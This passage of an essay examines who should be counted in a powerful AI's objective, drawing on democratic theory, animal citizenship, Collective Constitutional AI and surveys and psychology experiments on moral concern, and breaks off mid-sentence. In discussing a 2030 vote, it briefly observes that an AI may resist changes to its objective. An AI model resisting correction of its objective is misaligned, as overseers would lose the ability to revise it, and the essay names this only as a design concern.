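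Goodin's own principle gives a say to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a dam that would take water from the villages downstream. Under a narrower principle that counts only people affected by the actual decision, the villagers should have had a vote only if the town chose to build. Goodin's principle includes them from the start. Applied consistently, it leads to a worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He accepts this as an ideal but concedes that it may be neither feasible nor desirable in the world as it is.

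The principle covers interests, and someone else can represent an interest if its owner can't. Guardians already do this for young heirs and for people too ill to decide for themselves. Pablo Magaña applies the principle to animals. He thinks mammals' interest in avoiding pain is enough to include them, and that institutions can satisfy the principle by representing that interest without giving anyone an extra vote.

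Goodin argues that guardians must know their wards' interests and care enough to act on them, and that both become less likely with distance. If everyone has two children, you will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, too many to feel a special responsibility for each. (Goodin gives 256, but the error doesn't affect his point.) He therefore wants legal duties to protect distant generations, perhaps with a public commissioner to complain when the state breaks them, and he considers it undemocratic for a democracy to neglect this. Something similar seems true of animals. Marta knows her dog and wants it to do well, but nobody knows a wild herring that way, so herring would need general rules more than guardians.

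The main rival principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to the rules, but its defenders disagree about what being subject to them means. Some say it means having legal duties, and others add that you must be able to recognise the law as a legitimate authority. A hen fails both tests. But some think that being coerced is enough, which would clearly include a hen behind a locked door that an AI controls.

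The table shows how the two principles would treat several candidates if an AI made decisions for one country. It assumes that only felt interests count under Goodin's principle.

| Candidate | Everyone affected | Everyone subject to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| An adult citizen | A say | A say |
| A newborn baby | A say through a guardian | No say yet, unless coercion is enough |
| A foreigner whose river the AI dams | A say | No say |
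| Someone born in 2200 | Legal duties in place of a vote | No say now |
| A hen | A say through a guardian | No say, unless coercion is enough |
| An AI system that follows laws but feels nothing | No say | Perhaps a say |

Neither principle limits a say to humans. But if a say is based on interests, it's by no means obvious that everyone's say should be equal, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out. A hen that spends its whole life in a barn run by an AI has more at stake in the AI's decisions than a person who eats an egg once a week.

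In a narrower sense, the premise is true for now. Authorising something means understanding a proposal and agreeing to it, and no animal can do that, though some AI systems might one day. Ben Saunders defends a view of this kind in *Defining the demos* (2012), arguing that democracy is about people acting together, so only beings who can act in the relevant way can have a vote. This excludes some beings with interests. But he thinks there are limits on what voters may do to everyone else, similar to those that forbid a person who governs her own life from injuring her neighbour.

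### Animals as citizens

The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka would give some animals much more than protection. In *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, Kymlicka told Marshall that most people already agree that animals matter morally, but no country counts them among those on whose behalf it governs. He thinks this exclusion is the root cause of their exploitation, because it keeps their interests from influencing public policy.

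In their book *Zoopolis* (2011), Donaldson and Kymlicka sort animals by their relationship with humans:

- Domesticated animals, such as dogs and hens, would be citizens of the society they live in.
- Wild animals that avoid people would form sovereign communities with a claim to their own habitats.
- Animals that live among people without being tame, such as squirrels and city rats, would have a right to stay but not full citizenship.

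Kymlicka prefers this to Goodin's principle for two reasons. If politics just added up everyone's interests, wild animals would have to keep proving that they need their forest more than humans need the land. Domesticated animals would also lose the special claim they have because humans bred them to be dependent and then lived off their labour.

Citizens take part in politics, and Donaldson and Kymlicka model animals' participation on support for people with intellectual disabilities. *Political Animals?* (Grandjean 2014), a critical review of their book, explains that a dog shows which food, games and walks it prefers. People who know the dog well can interpret these signs and pass them on, and a public body could make sure that local and national decisions take account of them. Suppose the council plans to close the river path, and Marta's dog pulls towards it every morning. Marta can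 report this at the council meeting. If the dog had preferred the park, she would have reported that instead, so the dog's behaviour has some influence on the decision.

This works well for paths, but it can't give a dog a part in choosing an AI's objective. Nothing a dog does would count as favouring a wide target over a humans-only one. Its proxy would have to work out what was good for the dog and argue for that, so the judgement would be entirely human. Citizenship by proxy may give animals a say in how an AI treats them, but it doesn't let them authorise its objective.

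Grandjean objects that citizens answer for what they do, and animals can't. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that cats have no right to food that requires killing other animals, because every citizen's freedom stops where another's begins. Grandjean asks whether a cat that kills a mouse has then committed a crime. He says that holding the cat to a duty it can't understand would do violence to it, but that citizenship without duties would no longer be citizenship. Ladwig, in *Animal Rights*, adds that animals have no idea of themselves as free and equal citizens and can't intentionally influence a political community.

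These critics seem right that animals can't hold office or share in governing. But newborn babies can't either, and in many countries they are citizens from birth. They can inherit property, though no court would try them for damaging someone else's. Grandjean, who asks only that citizens be potentially responsible, could answer that babies will grow into their responsibilities. That answer doesn't cover people with the most profound cognitive disabilities, who are also citizens. Some people are therefore already citizens only in the sense that others govern on their behalf, and the objection about responsibility gives no reason to deny animals the same status.

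Paaske and Martin note in *When Animals Enter the Demos*, a 2026 post about their journal article, that wild animals alone number in the trillions. If there were just two trillion, and every animal and human had one vote, eight billion humans would have 0.4% of the votes. They also describe conflicts that voting handles badly. Wind turbines kill birds now but may help many more animals later by slowing climate change, and a predator's survival depends on other animals' deaths.

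Paaske and Martin support including animals in politics, but they think the usual fixes have drawbacks. Limiting citizenship to domesticated animals leaves out many wild ones that politics affects, and giving animals only a little formal influence may make their inclusion symbolic. An AI's designer could also count animals in the target without giving them votes. Animals then wouldn't dilute human votes, though their numbers could still dilute the weight humans get in the formula.

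### Deciding and benefiting

Even if only humans may choose an AI's target, they may choose one that benefits hens, because beings can benefit from a decision without having a say in it. Children cannot vote, for example, but the parliaments that adults elect still pay for primary schools.

Humans already protect other animals through ordinary politics. According to Cochrane (2019), in *An Outline of Sentientist Politics*, most states accept that animals that can feel have moral value of their own, which lawmakers must take into account, and a growing number write this into their constitutions. Legislatures elected by humans passed these laws, which protect animals that can't vote. So humans can authorise a policy that doesn't benefit only humans.

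The laws don't show that humans have authorised a wide empowerment target. Most of them protect animals from harm rather than promote their power, though a law that bans very small cages does a little of both. Surveys of whom people want an AI to count may also be informative, but answering a survey doesn't authorise a company to act on the answer. So the premise that most people haven't approved a wide target is true.

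Kymlicka's complaint about political exclusion is a practical one: if beneficiaries have no say, those who do may neglect them. The spread of factory farming alongside animal-welfare laws suggests that this happens. *Realizing Interspecies Democracy*, by Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, discusses two remedies. Donaldson wants to involve animals formally in political institutions, while Vink would change the law to cover them. The legal remedy could be stronger with an AI. A government can pass a law on cages without sending inspectors, but an AI whose objective really included hens would keep working for them without reminders. The hens would still depend on humans not to change that objective.

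### A humans-only target needs permission too

Nobody has held a vote on a humans-only target either. If a developer needs authorisation to include hens among the beings an AI empowers, it also needs authorisation to exclude them, because people who want hens to count have to live with the result too. If the argument is applied consistently, developers may not impose either target, and they may not even give an AI wide power until people have authorised one.

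The best reply is that a developer who includes only humans would be staying neutral. Vegans, farmers, believers and atheists nearly all agree that humans count and disagree only about who else does, so a humans-only target relies only on the view they share.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has developed a theory that could support this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true morality and build it into AI. People disagree deeply and reasonably about morality, so even a developer who was right would be imposing a contested view on others. Gabriel explores three ways of looking for such principles, and each gives a somewhat different beneficiary set.

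One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for their own different reasons. Human rights are his main example. A Christian may support a ban on torture because God made humans in his image, and an atheist because torture is agony. This approach supports including every human. But many people reject the claim that nothing else counts, so that claim isn't part of the overlap. The overlap probably includes the view that wanton cruelty to animals is wrong. The most natural result is an AI that promotes only human power but has some duty not to be cruel, which is close to what many defenders of a humans-only target want.

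Gabriel also considers a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance that hides people's moral beliefs too. Behind this veil, someone who might turn out to be a hen farmer or an animal-rights activist would want to avoid any target that either would find intolerable. She might accept a wide target with a human floor high enough to protect the farmer's living, or a humans-only target with strict rules on cages. Regan's version, which also hides species, would protect hens better, but few people who disagree about animals would accept it as neutral.

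His remaining approach is social choice, which combines people's actual views by voting or some other method. It could authorise either target. It also requires first deciding whose views to combine, so the dispute between Goodin's principle and its rival arises again.

All of this concerns fairness between people who disagree, but a compromise can be fair to both the farmer and the activist and still be terrible for the hen, if she matters as the activist believes. A state can often stay neutral in religious disputes by letting everyone worship as they like, but leaving hens out of an AI's objective is less neutral because the AI may then help to cage them. Kazeev and Phan have a related worry about a 2025 proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that the affected parties negotiate the standards for AI. If the parties hold bad values, the negotiation may endorse them.

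Kazeev and Phan's own test doesn't settle which beings should count. They treat a question as open to legitimate disagreement if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and if either answer is compatible with accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. One of their examples is the choice between economic growth and conservation, and whether to promote hens' power looks like a similar question. They want AI to adapt to different populations on such questions. An assistant can easily do this when it gives advice, but a single AI with power over a whole region can't act on the views of both the people who want it to promote hens' power and the people who don't.

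### What a legitimate procedure would need

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI. Abiri reports that the public's principles overlapped by only about half with the company's own. A model trained on the public version was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This shows that members of the public can help write an AI's principles without making the model worse.

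The experiment doesn't amount to authorisation, though. People use Claude in dozens of countries, and a thousand Americans can't consent for them. The company also remained free to ignore the result, and Abiri complains that its 2026 document doesn't mention the experiment. He wants public institutions to hold the authority. Citizens might help draft the principles, public bodies might interpret them through concrete cases, and regulators might require developers to train their models accordingly, but he says the right form is still unsettled.

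The result of a vote on the beneficiary set would depend heavily on how the ballot was designed. If people could only accept or reject a wide target, a humans-only target would win by default whenever they rejected it, even though no one had approved it. Both targets should therefore need the same level of support. Goodin favours supermajorities for decisions as big as amending a constitution. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and 55% of voters want a wide target with a human floor while 45% want a humans-only one. Neither passes, so the procedure needs a fallback that doesn't let either side win by default. For example, until one of the targets gains enough support, the AI could be limited to tasks that the people concerned have each agreed to.

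Animals' proxies could speak and present evidence without voting, which avoids the problem of numbers. Magaña mentions a similar idea for foreigners, in which countries send representatives to one another's legislatures who can speak but not vote. To keep this from becoming a formality, a rule could require those in charge of the procedure to answer the proxies' objections publicly before the vote. Proxies for AI systems would need closer scrutiny, since a company could use them to argue for giving its own products more power.

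Some outcomes should not be put to a vote, because a majority has no right to set an AI against a minority. Goodin thinks this limit follows from democracy itself, since the reasons for counting people's votes are also reasons not to let a vote destroy those people. The procedure should therefore guarantee minimum protection for each human whichever target wins, because even a humans-only target can sacrifice some people to others.

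Goodin also denies that one electorate may bind a later one, since later voters have the same right to make their own laws. Even a unanimous vote in 2030 couldn't legitimately make either target permanent. Keeping the target open to change is a demanding condition, since an AI may resist changes to its objective.

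## What surveys show about whom people want counted

Researchers have asked people about animals, nature and AI systems, but nobody has held a vote on which beings an AI should count. Their questions fall into three kinds that are easy to confuse. For a hen, these would be whether anyone should protect her, whether she should have rights or a say, and whether an AI that manages farmland should give her more room even if eggs then cost more. Many people would ban cruelty to hens but not want to pay more for eggs.

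Most of the figures come from three projects:

- The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run its survey on AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report on the newest wave, which covered 1,099 US adults in November and December 2024.
- Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024.
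- The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input into AI, surveyed 1,057 people in 67 countries with a non-profit that uses AI to study animal communication. The results are in Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) and Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?*

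| Kind of question | What the researchers asked, in short | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Is its welfare worth protecting for its own sake? (Dreksler and colleagues, US adults) | Animals 91%, AI with subjective experience 43%, AI without it 22% |
| Rights or a say | Should animals take part in human democracy, by voting, by advising or through a human proxy? (Earth Species Project) | 60% |
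| Rights or a say | Should an animal have a representative, such as a lawyer, if AI gave people more insight into its needs? (Collective Intelligence Project) | 43% |
| Rights or a say | Should sentient AI have legal rights? (AIMS, 2021–2023) | 38% |
| Rights or a say | Should AI with subjective experience have computing rights, such as energy, maintenance and self-development? (Dreksler and colleagues, US adults) | 49% |
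| Conflict | Should an AI advance a non-human's interests against human ones? | Not asked |

None of these researchers asked about the dead.

### Animals

The 91% is strong evidence against the idea that most Americans think only human welfare matters. It also fits the guess that an overlapping consensus would include some protection for animals. But protecting a hen's welfare is different from promoting her power, so someone who wants an AI to empower only humans could easily be among the 91%.

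In the global survey, 94% of people agreed at least somewhat that animals have their own forms of emotion. But 72% of those optimistic about AI and 52% of the pessimists saw humans as fundamentally superior to animals. Since 60% of the whole sample wanted animals to take part in democracy, some people almost certainly think humans are superior and still want animals to take part. So believing in human superiority doesn't have to lead to excluding animals, even if the argument from distinctiveness implies that it does.

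How much support animals get depends heavily on the question. The 60% combines people who want animals to vote with those who would give them an adviser's role or a human proxy. When the Collective Intelligence Project offered the same 1,057 people three approaches to protecting animals, 63% chose building ongoing relationships and communication, 25% chose including all voices in shared decisions, and 12% chose legal rights and representation.

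The survey's subject may also have made people more sympathetic. It was about using AI to understand what animals communicate, and people who have just imagined a whale talking may be more willing to support legal representation for it. Even so, one participant wrote that humans can barely tolerate a slightly different skin colour, let alone another species. The national figures are even less reliable. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 94% agreed in Pakistan and 16% in Canada, and warns that a single global policy may not work. But 1,057 people in 67 countries is an average of 16 per country, so a figure for one country could be based on very few answers.

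"Animals" is also a broad word. Faunalytics' *Human Beliefs About Animal Minds* notes this as a limitation of an interview study in several countries, since people think quite differently about animal minds depending on the species. If someone answers with a dog in mind, we learn little about their views on hens.

### AI systems

Dreksler and colleagues found that people are much less willing to protect AI systems than animals, even if the systems have subjective experience. They defined this as having a point of view from which to see or hear things and to feel pleasure or pain. Support for protecting such AI systems was closer to support for protecting businesses than to support for protecting animals or the environment.

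The public also supported duties for such systems more than civil rights. A strong majority agreed that the systems should answer for their actions, treat others well and be honest, while votes, citizenship and computing rights were among the least popular. Many respondents seem willing to impose duties without granting much in return, although the argument from reciprocity ties duties to protections.

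Of these questions, the one on computing rights is the closest to being about promoting an AI system's power, because more energy and self-development would let the system do more. A surprisingly high 49% supported these rights, compared with 35% of AI researchers. On legal rights, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites the 38% figure from Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), whose work covers 3,500 answers from the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS.

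The most quoted AIMS result is that 66% of respondents in the 2024 wave supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Dreksler and colleagues found less support for a government ban on AI with subjective experience, with 31% in favour and 41% against.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. The AIMS figure leaves out everyone who had no opinion, while 28% of the answers to Dreksler and colleagues' question took neither side. Without those answers, support for a ban rises to 43%, still far below the 66% in AIMS. Responses also depended on who would decide. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether developers should never choose to build such systems, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed, the reverse of the result for a government ban. "Sentient AI" may also sound more alarming than "AI with subjective experience".

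We can infer little from support for a ban on sentient AI about whom people want an AI to count. One person may want the ban because a machine that suffers would matter morally, and another because it would be a threat. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. If someone built a sentient system anyway, the two supporters of the ban might want to treat it very differently.

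### The choice that nobody offered

The researchers didn't ask about a humans-only target in these surveys, so the results don't show whether most people support or reject one. The closest questions all leave out something essential. Another poll may have asked about such a target.

The Collective Intelligence Project described a future in which AI systems combine human data with data from environmental sensors and wildlife to guide community decisions. This appealed somewhat to 59% of respondents and very much to 20%. But an AI can use data from a river without caring about the river, for example to help engineers decide where to put a flood wall. The scenario also didn't require people to give anything up.

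If AI let people communicate with animals, 63% of survey respondents would ban commands that override an animal's natural instincts for human benefit. Under such a ban, humans would give up a benefit so that animals kept some control over what they do. But the ban would only limit how people may use AI, and its supporters may not want an AI to promote animals' power.

The Earth Species Project also reports answers to a question about what the most profound change might be if people took the voices of animals and ecosystems seriously. One participant wrote that laws would put ecological balance before short-term economic gains, and the project reports 77% agreement with that answer. This may not show support for putting nature first, because some of those who agreed may have thought the answer was a good prediction but not a good policy.

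A better survey would describe an AI that manages a region's farmland and offer three objectives. The AI could promote only people's power and avoid cruelty to animals. It could promote animals' power too, provided that no person ended up with less power than they have today. Or it could promote both without that guarantee. The survey could also vary the animal and the rise in food prices, since people might accept a 5% rise to empower elephants but not a 50% rise to empower hens. Some people should also be asked about an AI that counts other AI systems, because the fear of losing control is greater there.

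### The public principles of 2023

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a more open question. They invited 1,002 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot, so any of them could have proposed that it consider animals.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start from, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off topic. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted.

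Huang and colleagues chose the principles by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A hypothetical statement about hens with 90% support in one group and 75% in the other would score 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, which is below the effective cut-off of 0.723. No statement could pass without at least 72% support in each group, so views that divided the public dropped out even if most people held them. This test was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a form of it.

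The final list had 75 principles, and none mentions animals, nature or an AI's own interests. Several put humans above AI. They favour responses that are least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans", that respect human autonomy, and that fit the role of "humanity's helpers". The principle about autonomy is the closest to a goal of empowerment, and it mentions only humans. The statement "AI should have emotion" was left out because too few people supported it.

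This list is weak evidence that the public wanted to leave animals out. None of the organisers' 21 examples mentioned animals or nature, though Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples made much difference. Some participants may have raised animals in statements that were left off the list. People choosing rules for a chatbot also have less reason to think about hens than people choosing rules for an AI that runs farms. Experts had mostly left non-humans out too. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a review in which 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles didn't address non-humans.

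The model trained on the public's list of principles still supported protecting dogs. When Huang and colleagues asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, it answered yes and added that all dogs deserve to live freely. The model trained on Anthropic's own principles declined to give advice. One of the public's principles opposes "torture, slavery, or cruelty" without specifying the victim. That principle may have led to the first model's answer, but a single answer isn't enough to establish the cause.

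### What the answers can authorise

Surveys can test claims about the public. The 91% figure, for example, is enough to reject the claim, which a developer might use to defend a humans-only target, that hardly anyone cares about animals for their own sake, at least in the United States. Surveys can also warn a developer that many people would find a target intolerable, and they can help officials write a fair ballot. But people who answer surveys usually don't know that a company might treat their answers as permission.

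The 2023 participants knew that their votes would have some effect, because the instructions said they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" of a leading AI lab. This brings the exercise closer to authorisation than an ordinary poll, but the organisers decided who could take part and which statements to keep. They admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted confused or off-topic statements in a trial. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* discusses these choices and acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with them. In the AIMS sample a year later, 48% reported no experience with robots or AI of the kinds listed, and such people will also have to live with whatever aims a powerful AI has.

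Trusting an AI to make decisions also doesn't amount to authorising it to serve other beings. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers more than 6,000 people surveyed in 2025, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. "On their behalf" suggests an AI that serves the person answering, and many of these people might object if it also served other animals, such as hens.

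Published summaries can also be misleading. The same report says that one in three people think their AI might be conscious. This appears to be based on the 36% who had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, but someone can feel understood by a program without thinking it is conscious. Another summary, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, says that over 90% of people believe animals have languages, cultures and emotions, but the Earth Species Project's own figure for culture is 63%.

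Even a well-worded question can give different results with different samples. Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, using its "representative sample" option. Support for banning sentient AI was 57%, nine points lower than in the main sample, and answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gap, so researchers can't count on removing it by adjusting for them.

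People also don't always act on what they tell researchers. In the main AIMS sample of 2024, 90% ate meat without restrictions and 0.5% were vegan. If that 90% and the 91% who want animal welfare protected both hold for US adults in general, at least 81% of adults eat meat without restrictions and want animal welfare protected. Someone can consistently eat meat and want farms to treat animals well, but most farmed animals live on factory farms. A developer who inferred people's values from their shopping would reach a different conclusion from one who read the surveys. We can't tell from either source which values people would keep if they had to choose an AI's objective and give something up for it.

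All the respondents were human, and the American samples included only adults. An AI system can fill in a questionnaire, but its answers depend partly on how its developer trained it. Hens, like Marta's dog, can't express a view on an AI's objective, so even a survey of everyone on Earth would show only what humans think about hens.

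## Psychology experiments on whether wider concern weakens concern for humans

Most Americans want animals protected, but surveys don't show whether people who come to care more about animals then care less about other people. According to the psychological form of the dilution objection, they do, because concern is limited, like money or time, and concern for hens or forests leaves less for humans.

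Some psychologists predict that wider concern instead strengthens concern for humans. People who commit atrocities often call their victims rats, apes or vermin, and these insults would have little effect if people ranked animals close to humans. The psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson developed this idea into the Interspecies Model of Prejudice. It holds that believing humans rank far above animals makes it easier to dehumanize other people, seeing them as less human and more like animals, and that this dehumanization leads to prejudice.

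Suppose Marta spends a winter learning what her dog can feel, and a family of refugees moves in upstairs. She will have less concern left for the family if concern is limited, but she may be more willing to help them if Costello and Hodson are right.

### Narrowing the gap between humans and animals

In *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, Costello and Hodson (2010) first measured people's beliefs. Those who thought animals and humans were relatively similar saw immigrants as more fully human, and people who saw immigrants as more fully human viewed them more favourably. This is only a correlation, and a general preference for hierarchy could explain it, because people who preferred some groups to dominate others were especially likely to deny that humans and animals are similar and also dehumanized immigrants more.

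The second study was an experiment in which participants read different editorials. One described animals as similar to humans, another described humans as similar to animals, and others stressed the divide between them. People who read that animals are like humans saw immigrants as more human than the other readers did, even if they were already highly prejudiced. Those who saw immigrants as more human also tended to feel more empathy and to think of immigrants and Canadians as one group, and both were associated with less prejudice. But the experiment varied only the editorial, so these last findings are again correlations.

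*When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) uses the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity to explain why the direction of the comparison matters. When people ask whether a hen is like a person, they start with what they know about hens. Hens, like people, feel hunger, fear and pain, so the two seem alike. When they ask whether a person is like a hen, they start with people, who also have languages and religions, so the two seem different.

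Bastian and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, 36 Australian students wrote about how humans and animals are similar, then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. Students who wrote that animals are like humans marked about 20, while those who wrote that humans are like animals marked about 14. The students chose which way to make the comparison, so those who already cared more about animals may have written differently.

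The second study assigned the direction of the comparison by giving 52 students one of two editorials. Readers of the animals-are-like-humans version marked 15 animals on average, and the others marked 10. The groups differed by 0.71 standard deviations (d = 0.71), which is fairly large. But Bastian and colleagues had removed two people from the lower-scoring group for marking more than 23 animals each. On a rough calculation, putting them back would shrink the gap to under 4 animals, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

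Only the third study measured concern for people. Bastian and colleagues assigned each of 109 non-vegetarian Canadian students one of three essay questions. Afterwards the students marked animals as before and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would feel like intervening if others treated Black people, Asians, Muslims, Aboriginal people or immigrants badly. The researchers excluded students who belonged to any of those groups from the intervention ratings, which left 90.

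| Essay question | Average number of animals marked | Average willingness to intervene for the human groups |
|---|---|---|
| What makes animals similar to humans? | 14.6 | 82.8 |
| What makes humans similar to animals? | 10.7 | 71.4 |
| What makes telephones similar to computers? | 10.9 | 77.0 |

The essay on how animals resemble humans increased concern for animals compared with both of the others (d = 0.67 and 0.61). Concern for the human groups was significantly higher after this essay than after the one on how humans resemble animals (d = 0.66). The telephone essay fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either. So the study doesn't show whether comparing animals to humans raised concern for people, comparing humans to animals lowered it, or both.

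Bastian and colleagues conclude that likening animals to humans increased concern for the human groups. But their comparison group combined the telephone essays with the humans-are-like-animals essays, which had the lowest scores. Compared with the telephone essays alone, the effect is about 0.36 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 120 people per group to detect that reliably, and this one had about 30.

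Even so, the result counts against the view that people have a limited amount of concern. The first essay added nearly four animals to the average student's list, and willingness to stand up for people didn't fall. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with a drop of at most two or three points on the 100-point scale. Students who marked more animals also tended to be more willing to intervene for people. But the study measured willingness to intervene, not whether students actually did. It also can't show a lasting effect, because students made their ratings in the same session as the essay.

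Costello (2012), in *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, studied White children aged six to ten. They attributed fewer uniquely human characteristics to a Black child than to a White one. Children who saw a wider gap between humans and animals were more prejudiced, even after accounting for their parents' prejudice and parenting style. Material that stressed similarities between humans and animals narrowed the gap the children saw, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it made them less prejudiced.

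Bastian and colleagues think comparing animals to humans increases concern partly by drawing attention to what animals can feel. *Inhuman animals*, a review by Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan (2023), describes experiments that cast doubt on this part of the explanation. Participants who learned that pigs are intelligent and sociable believed it and credited pigs with more of a mind, but their moral concern for pigs didn't increase. This suggests that changing what people believe about animals may not change whom they care about, at least when they eat those animals. It isn't a direct failure to replicate, because intelligence isn't the same as the capacity to feel.

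### People who put nature before other people

The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021). Across three studies with 985 participants, the researchers compared the moral worth people gave to animals and ecosystems with the worth they gave to marginalized or stigmatized groups of humans. More than a third of participants valued nature above these groups. Rottman and colleagues call these people tree-huggers and those with the opposite ranking human-lovers.

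Tree-huggers also tended to credit animals with more mental abilities, and members of the human groups with fewer. This is a problem for a simple version of Costello and Hodson's model, since someone can apparently humanize animals and dehumanize people at the same time. Gradidge and colleagues mention that threat also affects the two attitudes differently. People dehumanize human groups more when they find them threatening, but they credit threatening animals with more of some abilities, such as competence.

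However, part of this pattern may come from how Rottman and colleagues sorted their participants. Someone with an unusually low opinion of immigrants is more likely to be classed as a tree-hugger, even if their concern for nature is average. The tree-hugger group will therefore contain more people who dehumanize others than a group chosen only for caring about nature.

Rottman and colleagues also found that tree-huggers and human-lovers assigned the same total moral worth. The researchers had predicted this because people often treat moral concern as zero-sum, so that more for one means less for another. The finding counts against the idea that people who put nature first are more compassionate overall. But it's weak evidence that concern for nature reduces concern for people, as an invented example with four people shows.

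| Person | Concern for nature | Concern for human outgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Ana and Carla are tree-huggers, and Ben and Dan are human-lovers. Both pairs have an average total of 9. Yet Ana and Ben, who care most about nature, also care most about outgroups, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Tree-huggers and human-lovers will tend to have equal average totals whenever scores for nature and for outgroups are about equally spread out, whether or not concern for one reduces concern for the other.

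A much larger follow-up found less sign of a trade-off. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of 7,443 students and of about 640,000 people in nationally representative samples. The team included Bastian and all three researchers from the 2021 paper. At least 25% of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. People who put nature first were somewhat more biased against outgroups, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans.

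This is the strongest evidence of its kind because the study was large and the team registered its analyses in advance. But it compares different people, so it can't show how a person's concern for strangers would change if they began to care more about forests. Someone who cares about both may do so because of a kind upbringing.

### When the total is fixed

The results also depend on whether the task gives participants a fixed amount of concern to hand out. If they must divide 100 points, every point they give to hens is one they can't give to people. The rules of the task create this trade-off, so it isn't evidence about whether human concern is limited.

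Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, used both kinds of task to study how political views relate to the breadth of people's concern. In one study, participants divided a fixed total among humans and non-humans. More conservative people gave humans a larger share, with a standardized coefficient of 0.34 after accounting for age, gender and education (0 would mean no link).

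In the next study, participants could make the total as large as they liked. The link between conservatism and the share that went to humans dropped to 0.13. Political views didn't significantly predict how much people gave in total, to humans or to non-humans. So liberals gave humans a smaller share, but there was no reliable sign that they gave humans a smaller amount.

The share of concern a group gets can differ from the amount, because the share depends on everything else on the list. Suppose Ana gives humans 90 points and animals 10, while Ben gives humans 90 and animals 60. Both give humans the same amount, but it is 90% of Ana's total and only 60% of Ben's. If the task limited Ben to 100 points and he kept the same proportions, he would give humans 60 and appear to care about them less than Ana does.

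Tasks without a fixed total have the opposite weakness. Participants can rate one group highly without rating another lower, and some people give high ratings to everything. That makes concern for animals and concern for people appear to rise together, even if the two would compete in practice. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, a common questionnaire, has no fixed total, so a participant can place every entry on the list in the innermost circle. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes the scale as a graded measure of how far people extend moral concern beyond those close to them, to strangers, animals and plants.

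Concern for other beings sometimes competes with concern for humans and sometimes doesn't. A council with one empty field can't use all of it for both housing and a nature reserve, but a person can object to cruelty to hens without tolerating cruelty to prisoners. Even when money is limited, concern for animals might not reduce a person's giving to other people. Someone with $10 who used to keep $7 and give $3 to refugees might now keep $5, still give $3 to refugees and give $2 to a hen sanctuary. People who score high on the Moral Expansiveness Scale are more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns before their own interests.

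An experiment with real money could distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter would give everyone $10 to keep or donate, and show a film about the lives of hens to a randomly chosen half of them. In each half, some people could donate only to a charity for refugees, and others could also donate to a hen sanctuary. If concern itself is limited, the film should reduce donations to refugees even among people who can't donate to the sanctuary. If donations to refugees fall only when the sanctuary is an option, the cause is competition for money. Asking the same people to donate again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

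### Whether ranking humans first harms humans

Kymlicka has philosophical objections to ranking humans above animals, and he also uses these experiments to argue that the ranking harms people. In his New Statesman article *Human supremacism*, Kymlicka (2019) said that people who believe more strongly in human superiority are more likely to dehumanize immigrants, women and racial minorities. He added that the link is causal, because people express more prejudice after reading a news story about human superiority. He concluded that belief in human supremacy is "in fact counterproductive" as a way to fight dehumanization.

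Brandon Watson replied the next day in a blog post, *On Kymlicka on Human Supremacism* (2019), that this is far too much to conclude from small patches of evidence. His main objections are:

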